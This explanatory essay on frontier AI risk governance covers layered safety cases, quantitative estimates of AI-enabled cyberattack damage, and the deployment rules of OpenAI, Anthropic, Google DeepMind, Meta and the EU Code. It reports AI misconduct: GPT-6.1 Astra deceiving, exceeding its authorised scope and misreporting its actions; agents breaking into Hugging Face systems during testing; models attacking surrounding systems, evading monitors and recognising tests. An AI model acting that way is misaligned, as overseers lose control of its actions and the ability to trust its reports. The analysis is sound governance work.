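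- **Containment:** the developer secures both the sandbox in which the model works and the research systems around it, and keeps looking for weaknesses. It stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** the system should catch nearly all known types of misaligned behaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

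These are layers in the sense of the calculations above, because serious harm would normally require training to produce a harmful tendency, monitoring to miss it and containment to fail. A model's ability to recognise tests could cause more than one layer to fail at once, so the check for it is especially important. The automatic pause addresses a different shared weakness, which is that several monitors sending all their alerts to one person would fail together if that person were inattentive. With the pause, the run would stop in that case.

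The guidelines call for a dissent report on the argument itself. A colleague looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. Whether the three reviewers catch more faults than one depends on how differently they look at the case, as it did for the 27 programs. If they all rely on the same summary from the training team, they all miss what it leaves out, and the dissent report becomes the main protection against those omissions.

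A safety case can also stop being valid after it is approved. The guidelines therefore require a plan for pausing every affected training run when someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw. Several runs may depend on the same containment software, so one flaw in it would weaken all their safety cases at once.

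## Replacing ratings with estimated probabilities

Ratings such as "low" cannot be added together, so some researchers want developers to estimate probability and harm directly instead, and compare the result with a tolerance stated in advance. These estimates are on ratio scales, so a developer can multiply the parts of one risk and add different risks together in units such as dollars or deaths per year.

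Risks expressed in a common unit can be added together and held to a single limit, as in US rocket launches. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that the industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It now has one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The permitted total hardly changed, but each of the old limits worked like a veto. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would now pass, because the low risks compensate for the high one.

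Nuclear regulators switched from words to numbers in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilities in reactor safety. Critics attacked its estimates, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor events.

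### How SaferAI builds an estimate

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored developers' frameworks in percentages, has made one of the first attempts to replace ratings with estimated probabilities for AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks. In one example, a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. The group gets in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money.

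The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They favour attacks that have been common and drop those that are unrealistic or nearly identical to others. They also leave out attacks where they expect AI to make little difference.

They then split each scenario into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

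To estimate the attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining access or moving through a network. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step worked, and the researchers multiply these estimates.

The researchers next estimated a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. For ransomware against small companies, they estimated 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and $0.8 million of damage per success. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

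Some of these inputs are themselves calculated from several rough guesses. To get 10 groups, the researchers started with about 700 criminal affiliates and assumed that some 200 were teams of about ten people, that 40% of those teams attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. Sources disagreed widely about the second 40%, and the researchers chose the figure that was easiest to use. Anyone who thinks 80% is more realistic can double the total to about $205 million. If the risk had only been rated "moderate", nobody could have traced the disagreement to that one number.

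To include AI, the researchers need to link what a model can do in tests to what criminals could do with it. They use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking.

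Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for the ransomware scenario. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five difficulty levels. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

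The link to the benchmarks is the weakest part of the method. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom payments, partly because it includes encryption tasks. But they acknowledge that neither benchmark is likely to have much to do with the size of a ransom.

The last step combines the estimates by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many thousands of repetitions, the results show how likely different amounts of yearly damage are, given what the experts believe.

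### The nine cyberattack models

The table lists the nine scenarios and compares expected damage with late-2025 AI against the baseline without AI. Attackers range from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attacker's level | Expected damage with late 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect a company's payments | 1 | Higher (largest proportional rise) |
| Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
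| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding an online service with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this doesn't show that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging.

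The two decreases may be partly an artefact. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' answers gave these totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
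|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

(The $103 million is not directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million. One is the peak of a lopsided distribution, whose average is higher, and the other is a product of single estimates.)

The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and these differences multiply in the total. Only simulated experts assessed the other eight scenarios, so the totals for those scenarios may also be too low.

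Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism. The figures are also for older models than those now in use, and OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. They don't account for safeguards, because the researchers assumed that attackers could use all of a model's capabilities.

### Whether to ask experts for the total

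Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked the SaferAI team whether this detail produces better estimates than showing experts a model and asking them how much damage it will do in a year. Roger guessed that the direct question would work better, especially if the experts knew more about the model than just its benchmark scores.

One reason was that the factors affect each other. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert who is asked for the total can take both effects into account, but SaferAI's calculation treats the main factors as independent. Suppose two futures are equally likely. One has 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each, and the other has 300 costing $3 million each. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × $2 million, or $400 million, but the true average loss is $500 million because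 the future with more attacks also has costlier ones.

The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on them more readily. They pointed to a standard textbook that cites three studies, from 1988 to 1996, in favour of detailed questions. They conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained from the detail. But defenders need to know which step of an attack AI helps with most, and a total alone would not show that.

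Roger thought easier agreement was a poor reason to ask experts narrow questions instead of asking for the total. He argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and the organisers hide that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. The team answered that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. The team would like to use both methods and compare them, but has so far lacked the time and money.

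GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combined a risk model of worms, which are self-spreading malicious software, with a 2025 survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Respondents estimated what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. GovAI concluded from the model and survey together that the added damage could plausibly reach billions a year. The two methods support each other less than they seem to, because an interim version of the report had informed the survey.

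Roger's objection about the formula is stronger than the team's case for a decision on deployment, where the total matters most, but weaker if the aim is to find out what to fix. Cybercrime is one of the few areas where incident data could eventually show which method predicts better, although SaferAI has not yet tested its models against such data.

### Carrying a range through the calculation

A developer that distrusts single figures can keep its verbal levels but define each by a numerical range. Koessler and colleagues give the examples of a 1–5% likelihood and a severity of 10,000–100,000 deaths. The developer then multiplies the two low ends together and the two high ends together to get a range for the risk.

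Suppose it describes the ransomware baseline as "few" groups making "frequent" attempts that do "moderate" damage, and defines those words by the ranges Murray and colleagues used. The chance of success stays at 6.4% to keep the example simple.

| Input | Low end | Best guess | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Few" criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| "Frequent" attempts per group each year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
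| Chance of success | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| "Moderate" damage per success | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Damage per year | $1.7 million | $102 million | $2.4 billion |

The high end of the result is about 1,450 times the low end because the inputs' high-to-low ratios multiply (40 × 6.7 × 5.4). Better information about the number of groups would narrow the result most, because that range is by far the widest.

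If the ranges are firm limits, the result holds however the inputs are related. But the researchers' ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so values outside them are possible and the relation between the inputs matters. If all three inputs tend to be high or low together, there is a 90% chance that yearly damage is between $1.7 million and $2.4 billion. If they are independent, a high value for one will often meet a low value for another, and the 90% range shrinks to roughly $7 million to $600 million. (This assumes that each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

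That difference can decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 5% chance that damage exceeds $1 billion a year. With the same three words and definitions, the chance is about 2% if the inputs are independent and about 11% if they rise and fall together, so the risk is acceptable only in the first case.

### Thresholds, tiers and budgets

An estimated probability needs a threshold to be compared with. Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more extra deaths from heart attacks than from shark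 attacks.

"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are preferable in principle because harm is what people care about, and a dangerous capability may never lead to any. But it considers risk estimates for AI too unreliable to decide a release. It therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test for more reliably. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and then estimates the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. The paper recommends that this estimate inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it.

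Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates, or having different assessors estimate different steps so that nobody can easily steer the overall result. The second suggestion is a reason to ask detailed questions even if they don't produce more accurate estimates.

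Someone also has to decide what probability of harm is acceptable, and other industries' limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), which came out of a 2025 Oxford meeting of experts, gives estimates a more direct role. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with required protections for each tier. If protections cannot bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the developer should not deploy it. In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. With estimates as wide as those for ransomware, one system could easily fall into several tiers. Caputo and colleagues accept this limit and recommend numerical tiers only where the error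 bars are tolerable, with cybersecurity as a promising place to start.

They also note that society bears the combined risk from all developers. Standard units would let a regulator add up the companies' contributions. Estimates can also be added up across many small harms. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, companies' frameworks typically focus on single events that cause large-scale harm, whereas cybercrime causes damage through many separate incidents. None of the 128 ransomware attacks in the baseline would count as severe under OpenAI's definition, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but an estimate of yearly damage includes them all.

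Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the total risk tolerance for one AI system into separate budgets for the training data, the hardware and the model. They propose software that estimates from the system's behaviour how much of each budget is in use and intervenes when necessary. Suppose each part has a budget of 2 units and the estimated risks are 4 for the data, 1 for the hardware and 1 for the model. The total of 6 is within the overall budget, but the data are at twice their limit. Banerjee and Raju therefore want every part to stay within its own budget, which follows the same logic as the three separate limits for rockets.

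Dividing the risk this way is partly a convention, since bad data do harm only through a model trained on them. Banerjee and Raju call the sum an approximation and do not claim that the parts are independent causes. Their mathematical guarantees depend on well-calibrated estimates, so the budgets cannot make up for a poor risk model.

### Harms that are hard to put a number on

A scenario that nobody has modelled counts as zero when risks are added up. Murray and colleagues say that covering a larger share of cyber risk accurately would take many more than nine models. Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to model. Experts can estimate how much AI would increase an existing kind of attack, but a new kind has a baseline of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so they have to come up with the number of attackers and attempts from scratch.

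Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, has no record of past catastrophes and no agreed list of steps leading to it. Caputo and colleagues consider its severity hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary widely. SaferAI's team is taking a more qualitative approach to it than to cyberattacks. For harms that are hard to measure, Caputo and colleagues suggest defining tiers by scenarios. A system would be in the top tier if a harmful scenario came about in full, and in a lower tier if there were only partial signs of it.

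A developer that follows this advice will have dollar estimates for some risks and verbal levels for others, and it cannot add the two. In the running example, it could replace the rating for misuse safeguards with the chance that an attacker gets past them, which Murray and colleagues suggest as an extra factor in their formula. Plan A's 4 might become 2% and Plan B's 3 might become 10%, and the developer could then calculate the effect on expected damage. Alignment evidence has no comparable place in a formula whose other terms are known. Replacing a 4 with "0.1% chance of losing control" would add no evidence. The developer would do better to keep a separate verbal limit for that risk than to add a guess to the total, where it would be hard to notice.

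## When frontier AI frameworks block deployment

Developers still set most of their deployment limits in words. Under many of these limits, a developer can release a model with a dangerous capability if its safeguards are good enough. This is a conditional veto, because poor safeguards block deployment only once the model's capability has passed a set level.

Under such a rule, a developer may deploy a model only if, in every risk category,

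capability is below the threshold, or safeguards are good enough.

Assessors take the better of the ratings for capability margin and safeguards within each category, then the worst of these results across the categories. This is one of the rules whose outcome stays the same if the ratings on a shared scale are given new labels in the same order. Strong safeguards can make up for dangerous knowledge of biology, but a good result in biology can't make up for a poor one in cybersecurity.

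A rule like this can also leave out some factors entirely. If a capability margin of 3 or 4 means that a model has not reached any threshold, Plan A and Plan B both pass regardless of their other ratings.

### OpenAI's rules of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Assessors rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. The highest rating in any category became the model's overall score. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

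OpenAI would have reached the same decision without an overall score, by blocking deployment if any of the four categories was rated above medium. The overall score was the highest of the four ratings, so it was medium or below exactly when all four were.

In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI dropped the overall score and the low and medium levels. It now tracks three categories and attaches requirements to the two remaining levels.

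| Category | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High-standard security, and High-standard misuse safeguards before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus High-standard safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | High-standard security | The same halt |

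OpenAI's framework sets requirements for each rating separately and has no step for considering whether three serious ratings together are worse than one. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated the model it launched on 17 November Critical in cybersecurity and High in both other categories. In the table, the High rating for self-improvement triggers only a security requirement that the other two ratings already trigger.

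Before deploying a model at High or above, OpenAI must find that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearly better organised, but argued that it is not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally omit how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

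The objection is fair, but it also applies to the 2023 rule. Although "Medium or below" sounds firmer than "sufficiently minimize", someone still had to judge how far the safeguards lowered a rating. When OpenAI dropped the four-level score, it made that judgement explicit but gave up a fixed cut-off that outsiders could have cited against it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a model's own tendencies indirectly, through what OpenAI calls research categories. If a model has High or Critical capabilities and testers find that it tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to make the case that those safeguards would work despite that behaviour. If a model might deliberately do badly on tests, OpenAI has to work around this or assume a cautious upper bound on its capabilities.

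OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 version of its framework, which it plans to change again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced a broader version covering monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at deployment. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its documentation for training runs.

### GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical and released

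Astra was the first test of the strictest column in the table. OpenAI's handling of the model took less than a month:

- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.
- **18 August:** OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to meet new security requirements.
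- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI also paused to secure its training environments. During an earlier test of hacking skills, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

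Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. Read literally, the table required the company to stop all further development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, but after the two-week pause OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that the rating was not final until September, and that by 18 August it had set its strictest security requirements for work on Astra.

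The framework leaves open what a Critical standard must contain. The developer writes the standard it has to meet, and can do so after learning which safeguards it is able to build. The veto is therefore closer to conditional than absolute, and its condition has not yet been set.

In September, OpenAI required safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with the model's help, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. It stated these requirements as goals and set no maximum failure rate for either.

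OpenAI did publish evidence. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request past the model. However, the prompts were chosen to be hard, and refusal is only the first layer of protection. OpenAI also uses automatic filters, investigates suspicious accounts and sets tighter limits for users it considers risky.

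Another test used the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation and measured whether the model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's detailed safety document. OpenAI explained that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh this absence against evidence that the model can recognise tests.

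OpenAI's safeguards included the terms of the release. It first gave advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers and planned to widen it later for defensive work. It also monitored the model's reasoning and actions with a system that could stop a task automatically, and warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt harmless work. In August, OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

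Astra was cleared for deployment because its safeguards compensated for its capability, which the framework allows. The company had to judge how much compensation was enough, and another company could have delayed deployment given the same figures.

### How a capability gets its rating

Assessors also use judgement a step earlier, when they decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. Astra did much better than its predecessor on that test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results, together with experts' tests on a browser and an operating system, convinced OpenAI that the model was Critical.

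In biology, OpenAI added three tests for the Critical level and kept an older one. The table gives the best score from Astra or, where OpenAI reported one, from a version trained not to refuse.

| Task | Best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a harmless virus's shell will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
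| Predict which animal cells three bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how bacteria-infecting viruses and their hosts' DNA will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The model missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI did not need a rule for combining mixed results. It would have needed one if the model had passed the first test and failed the others. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was difficult. A score of 0.528 against a limit of 0.600 is reassuring only if the limit is roughly right.

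OpenAI treats a low score on such tests as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold, but a high score only as a reason to gather more evidence, such as from trials with experts. The final rating is a "holistic judgment" based on everything the assessors know.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, which had been due in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

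The model fell short on alignment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what someone had asked for without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Nobody at OpenAI blamed a new dangerous capability or weak protection against malicious users.

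The public evidence suggests that OpenAI made the decision by judgement. The 2025 framework has no pass mark for deception or for staying within scope. Under the research categories, a model's tendency to deceive would weaken the case for its safeguards, but OpenAI would still have to decide by how much. The company may well have had an internal cut-off, since it had introduced alignment tests for Astra models that could block even internal use. But someone who had read only the framework could not have predicted that GPT-6 Astra would pass and GPT-6.1 Astra would fail.

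The two decisions are more consistent than they look. GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and OpenAI released it. With GPT-6.1, OpenAI had much the same kind of monitoring available and did not let it make up for worse alignment. It had given the reason on 1 September, writing that monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. In practice, OpenAI let better alignment offset weaker monitoring but did not let monitoring offset worse alignment. That rule is sensible for a model that can sometimes get past its monitors, and it would be more useful to outsiders if OpenAI wrote it down.

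This case supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. If the decision rested on a comparison with the previous model, a worse GPT-6 Astra would have made GPT-6.1 easier to approve. The decision also caused only a short delay, because OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready about seven weeks later. A developer's willingness to hold back a model for a few weeks is weak evidence about what it would do if the fix took two years.

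### Anthropic moves from conditions to a weighing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set a conditional veto much like OpenAI's. Each capability threshold required one standard for deployment and another for security. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 protections. If Anthropic could not put these in place at once, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or substituting a weaker model. If it could not do that either, it had to restrict or withdraw the model.

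Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic instead assesses each threat, then assesses the overall risk, and then determines whether the benefits of its work justify that risk. The February risk report followed the same pattern under an earlier release of version 3, with four ratings and a single cost-benefit conclusion.

Under the conditional veto in version 2.2, a model's usefulness could not make up for missing safeguards. Under version 3.4 it can, at least in principle, so anything else Anthropic considers valuable can compensate for lower safety. Anthropic has not stated how much benefit would justify a risk that it rated "moderate".

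Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to study the best models and influence the industry. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do together.

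Whether this argument works depends on how much a pause would change rivals' behavior. Suppose Anthropic contributes 1 percentage point to a yearly risk of catastrophe and its rivals together contribute 2. If Anthropic paused and the rivals' risk rose to 2.5 points because safety research suffered, the total would still fall from 3 points to 2.5. The pause would increase total risk only if the rivals' risk rose by more than 1 point. That could happen, but a company with much to gain from continuing is badly placed to estimate it.

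Critics object mainly that the new policy never requires Anthropic to stop. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic could approve a series of releases, each slightly riskier than the last, by judging each time that large benefits outweighed the risks. If the policy set a fixed threshold, one of those releases would eventually cross it.

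Anthropic's defenders can answer that the old conditions were less fixed than they looked. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard by clarifying that it did not cover sophisticated insiders, eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a model. This is a real weakness of rules that a company writes for itself. But people outside the company were able to notice and criticise the change because they had a rule to compare it with. They would find it much harder to notice that a company had become more lenient in how it weighs risks.

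### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels (CCLs), which are capability thresholds for severe threats. When a model reaches one, the company has to make a case that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before making the model generally available. This is again a conditional veto, and lifting it depends on a judgement that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The company also applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level.

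Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, added tracked capability levels in some domains. An extra level allows a graded response near a threshold, much as a review zone does around a veto line.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, in the version of February 2025, comes closer to OpenAI's 2023 rule. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works out threat scenarios that could lead to them. It then puts a model in one of three classes:

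- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help with any such scenario, and Meta may release it with suitable protections.
- **High:** the model gives significant help but not enough to carry a scenario out. Meta does not release it until protections have brought the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate this in the planned deployment. Meta stops development.

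Meta's policy allows release only if the risk is no more than moderate, and a single scenario above that level is enough to block it. This rule is stricter than it sounds because Meta was best known at the time for publishing its models' weights, and people can remove many safeguards from a model they run themselves. In April 2026 Meta updated the policy as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which sets out threat models, testing methods and deployment thresholds. It released the framework alongside Muse Spark, a model whose weights it did not publish.

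### Each risk and the overall risk under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice is the only document here that requires a developer to determine both that each systemic risk is acceptable and that the overall risk is acceptable. The developer must first define measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If it cannot determine that both conditions are met, it may not proceed. It must add protections, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw one already on the market, and then assess the risks again.

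Read literally, this requires every risk to be acceptable, so one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. That answers a question Ziosi and colleagues consider unclear. The second finding is meant to catch a model that narrowly passes each test but carries too much risk in total.

The Code doesn't specify how to combine the separate risks into an overall risk. A developer that rates its risks in words can satisfy the requirement by writing that they are acceptable taken together, and a regulator would have trouble proving that they aren't.

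Each finding has to include a safety margin, which should allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that the tests failed to bring out, and protections that people find ways around. A developer that tolerates a 1% risk but thinks its estimates could be too low by a factor of three should accept only risks that it estimates at about 0.33% or less. Four independent risks at that level add up to about 1.3%, so a margin on each risk also keeps the total down.

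Frameworks that rate risk in words need a different kind of margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Code and California's law, describes one. OpenAI has treated a model as past a capability threshold whenever it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is also how Astra came under stricter controls on 7 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

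The document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI may not deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards is above acceptable levels, and it records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The document doesn't mark any tier as unacceptable. OpenAI released Astra, which met the Critical threshold, and that threshold is worded almost the same as the third cyber tier.

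A model's tier can depend on one word. The second tier for loss of control includes models that can "reliably" evade detection, including by people who monitor their reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra "sometimes" got past its monitors in sabotage tests, so someone has to decide how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so "reliably".

The Code does not require independent outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. This saves effort on small updates, but the comparison has to cover the model's behaviour as well as its abilities, because an update can be worse than the released model, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

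### When competitors lack safeguards

Several frameworks let a developer relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to OpenAI's clause in 2025. The reasoning is that withholding dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can already get it elsewhere.

Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's release, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, under which the company would have acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind made adopting some measures conditional on whether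 other developers adopt similar ones.

These clauses are weak because they compare each developer's contribution with a background risk that the developers create together. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, and five companies each find that relaxing their safeguards would add 0.3 percentage points. Each company considers its addition modest and goes ahead, and the chance rises to 3.5%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival slows this increase but doesn't stop it, because the company with the weakest safeguards sets the floor.

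A competitor clause can also be implicit in the definition of a rating. Meta's "critical" class requires that a model *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. Once a rival's model can enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model no longer meets that definition. Its rating falls even though the model has not changed, and no one has to invoke an exception or announce anything.

For biology, OpenAI decides whether to rate a model High by asking how much it helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of AI models. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's release in 2026 cannot lower the rating. OpenAI could respond to the release by reducing the safeguards that the rating requires, but it would have to admit this publicly. This seems the better arrangement, because the rating still reflects how dangerous the model is and everyone can see the exception.

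The table sorts the rules by what they let a developer do with a bad rating.

| Rule | What blocks deployment | Exception or flexibility | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Any category above medium after safeguards | None comparable to the later competitor clause | Veto |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Rival releases without comparable safeguards | Conditional veto |
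| OpenAI's alignment bar for GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding authorised scope | No published pass mark | Open judgement |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Capability threshold reached without the required standard | Equivalent interim measures; rivals without safeguards | Conditional veto |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Benefits do not justify the overall risk | No fixed level of risk | Compensation, by open judgement |
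| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical capability level reached without adequate protections | Some measures depend on adoption by others | Conditional veto |
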